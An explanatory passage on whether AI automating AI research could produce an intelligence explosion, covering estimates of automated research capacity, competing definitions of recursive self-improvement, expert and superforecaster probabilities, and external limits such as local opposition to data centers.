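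Chan and colleagues are more concerned about an explosion, though they say the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for one. The authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and Davidson. They argue that, after full automation, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Experiments could become the bottleneck if they need more computing power as models grow, but the evidence they find on this is mixed. They have no direct evidence on how far slow steps such as training would limit progress.

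The term "self-improvement" has caused some of the same confusion as "foom". METR (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, and others only for progress without human help. AI development already meets the loosest definition. In the same note, two of the economists who did the calculation wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming.

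Forecasts differ widely. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

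People outside the companies can also slow the loop. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The most important missing number is how much more research people get done with a more capable model. The companies could measure this with a randomized trial, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. If the newer model scored one point higher than the older one, the result could be compared directly with the 15% threshold.
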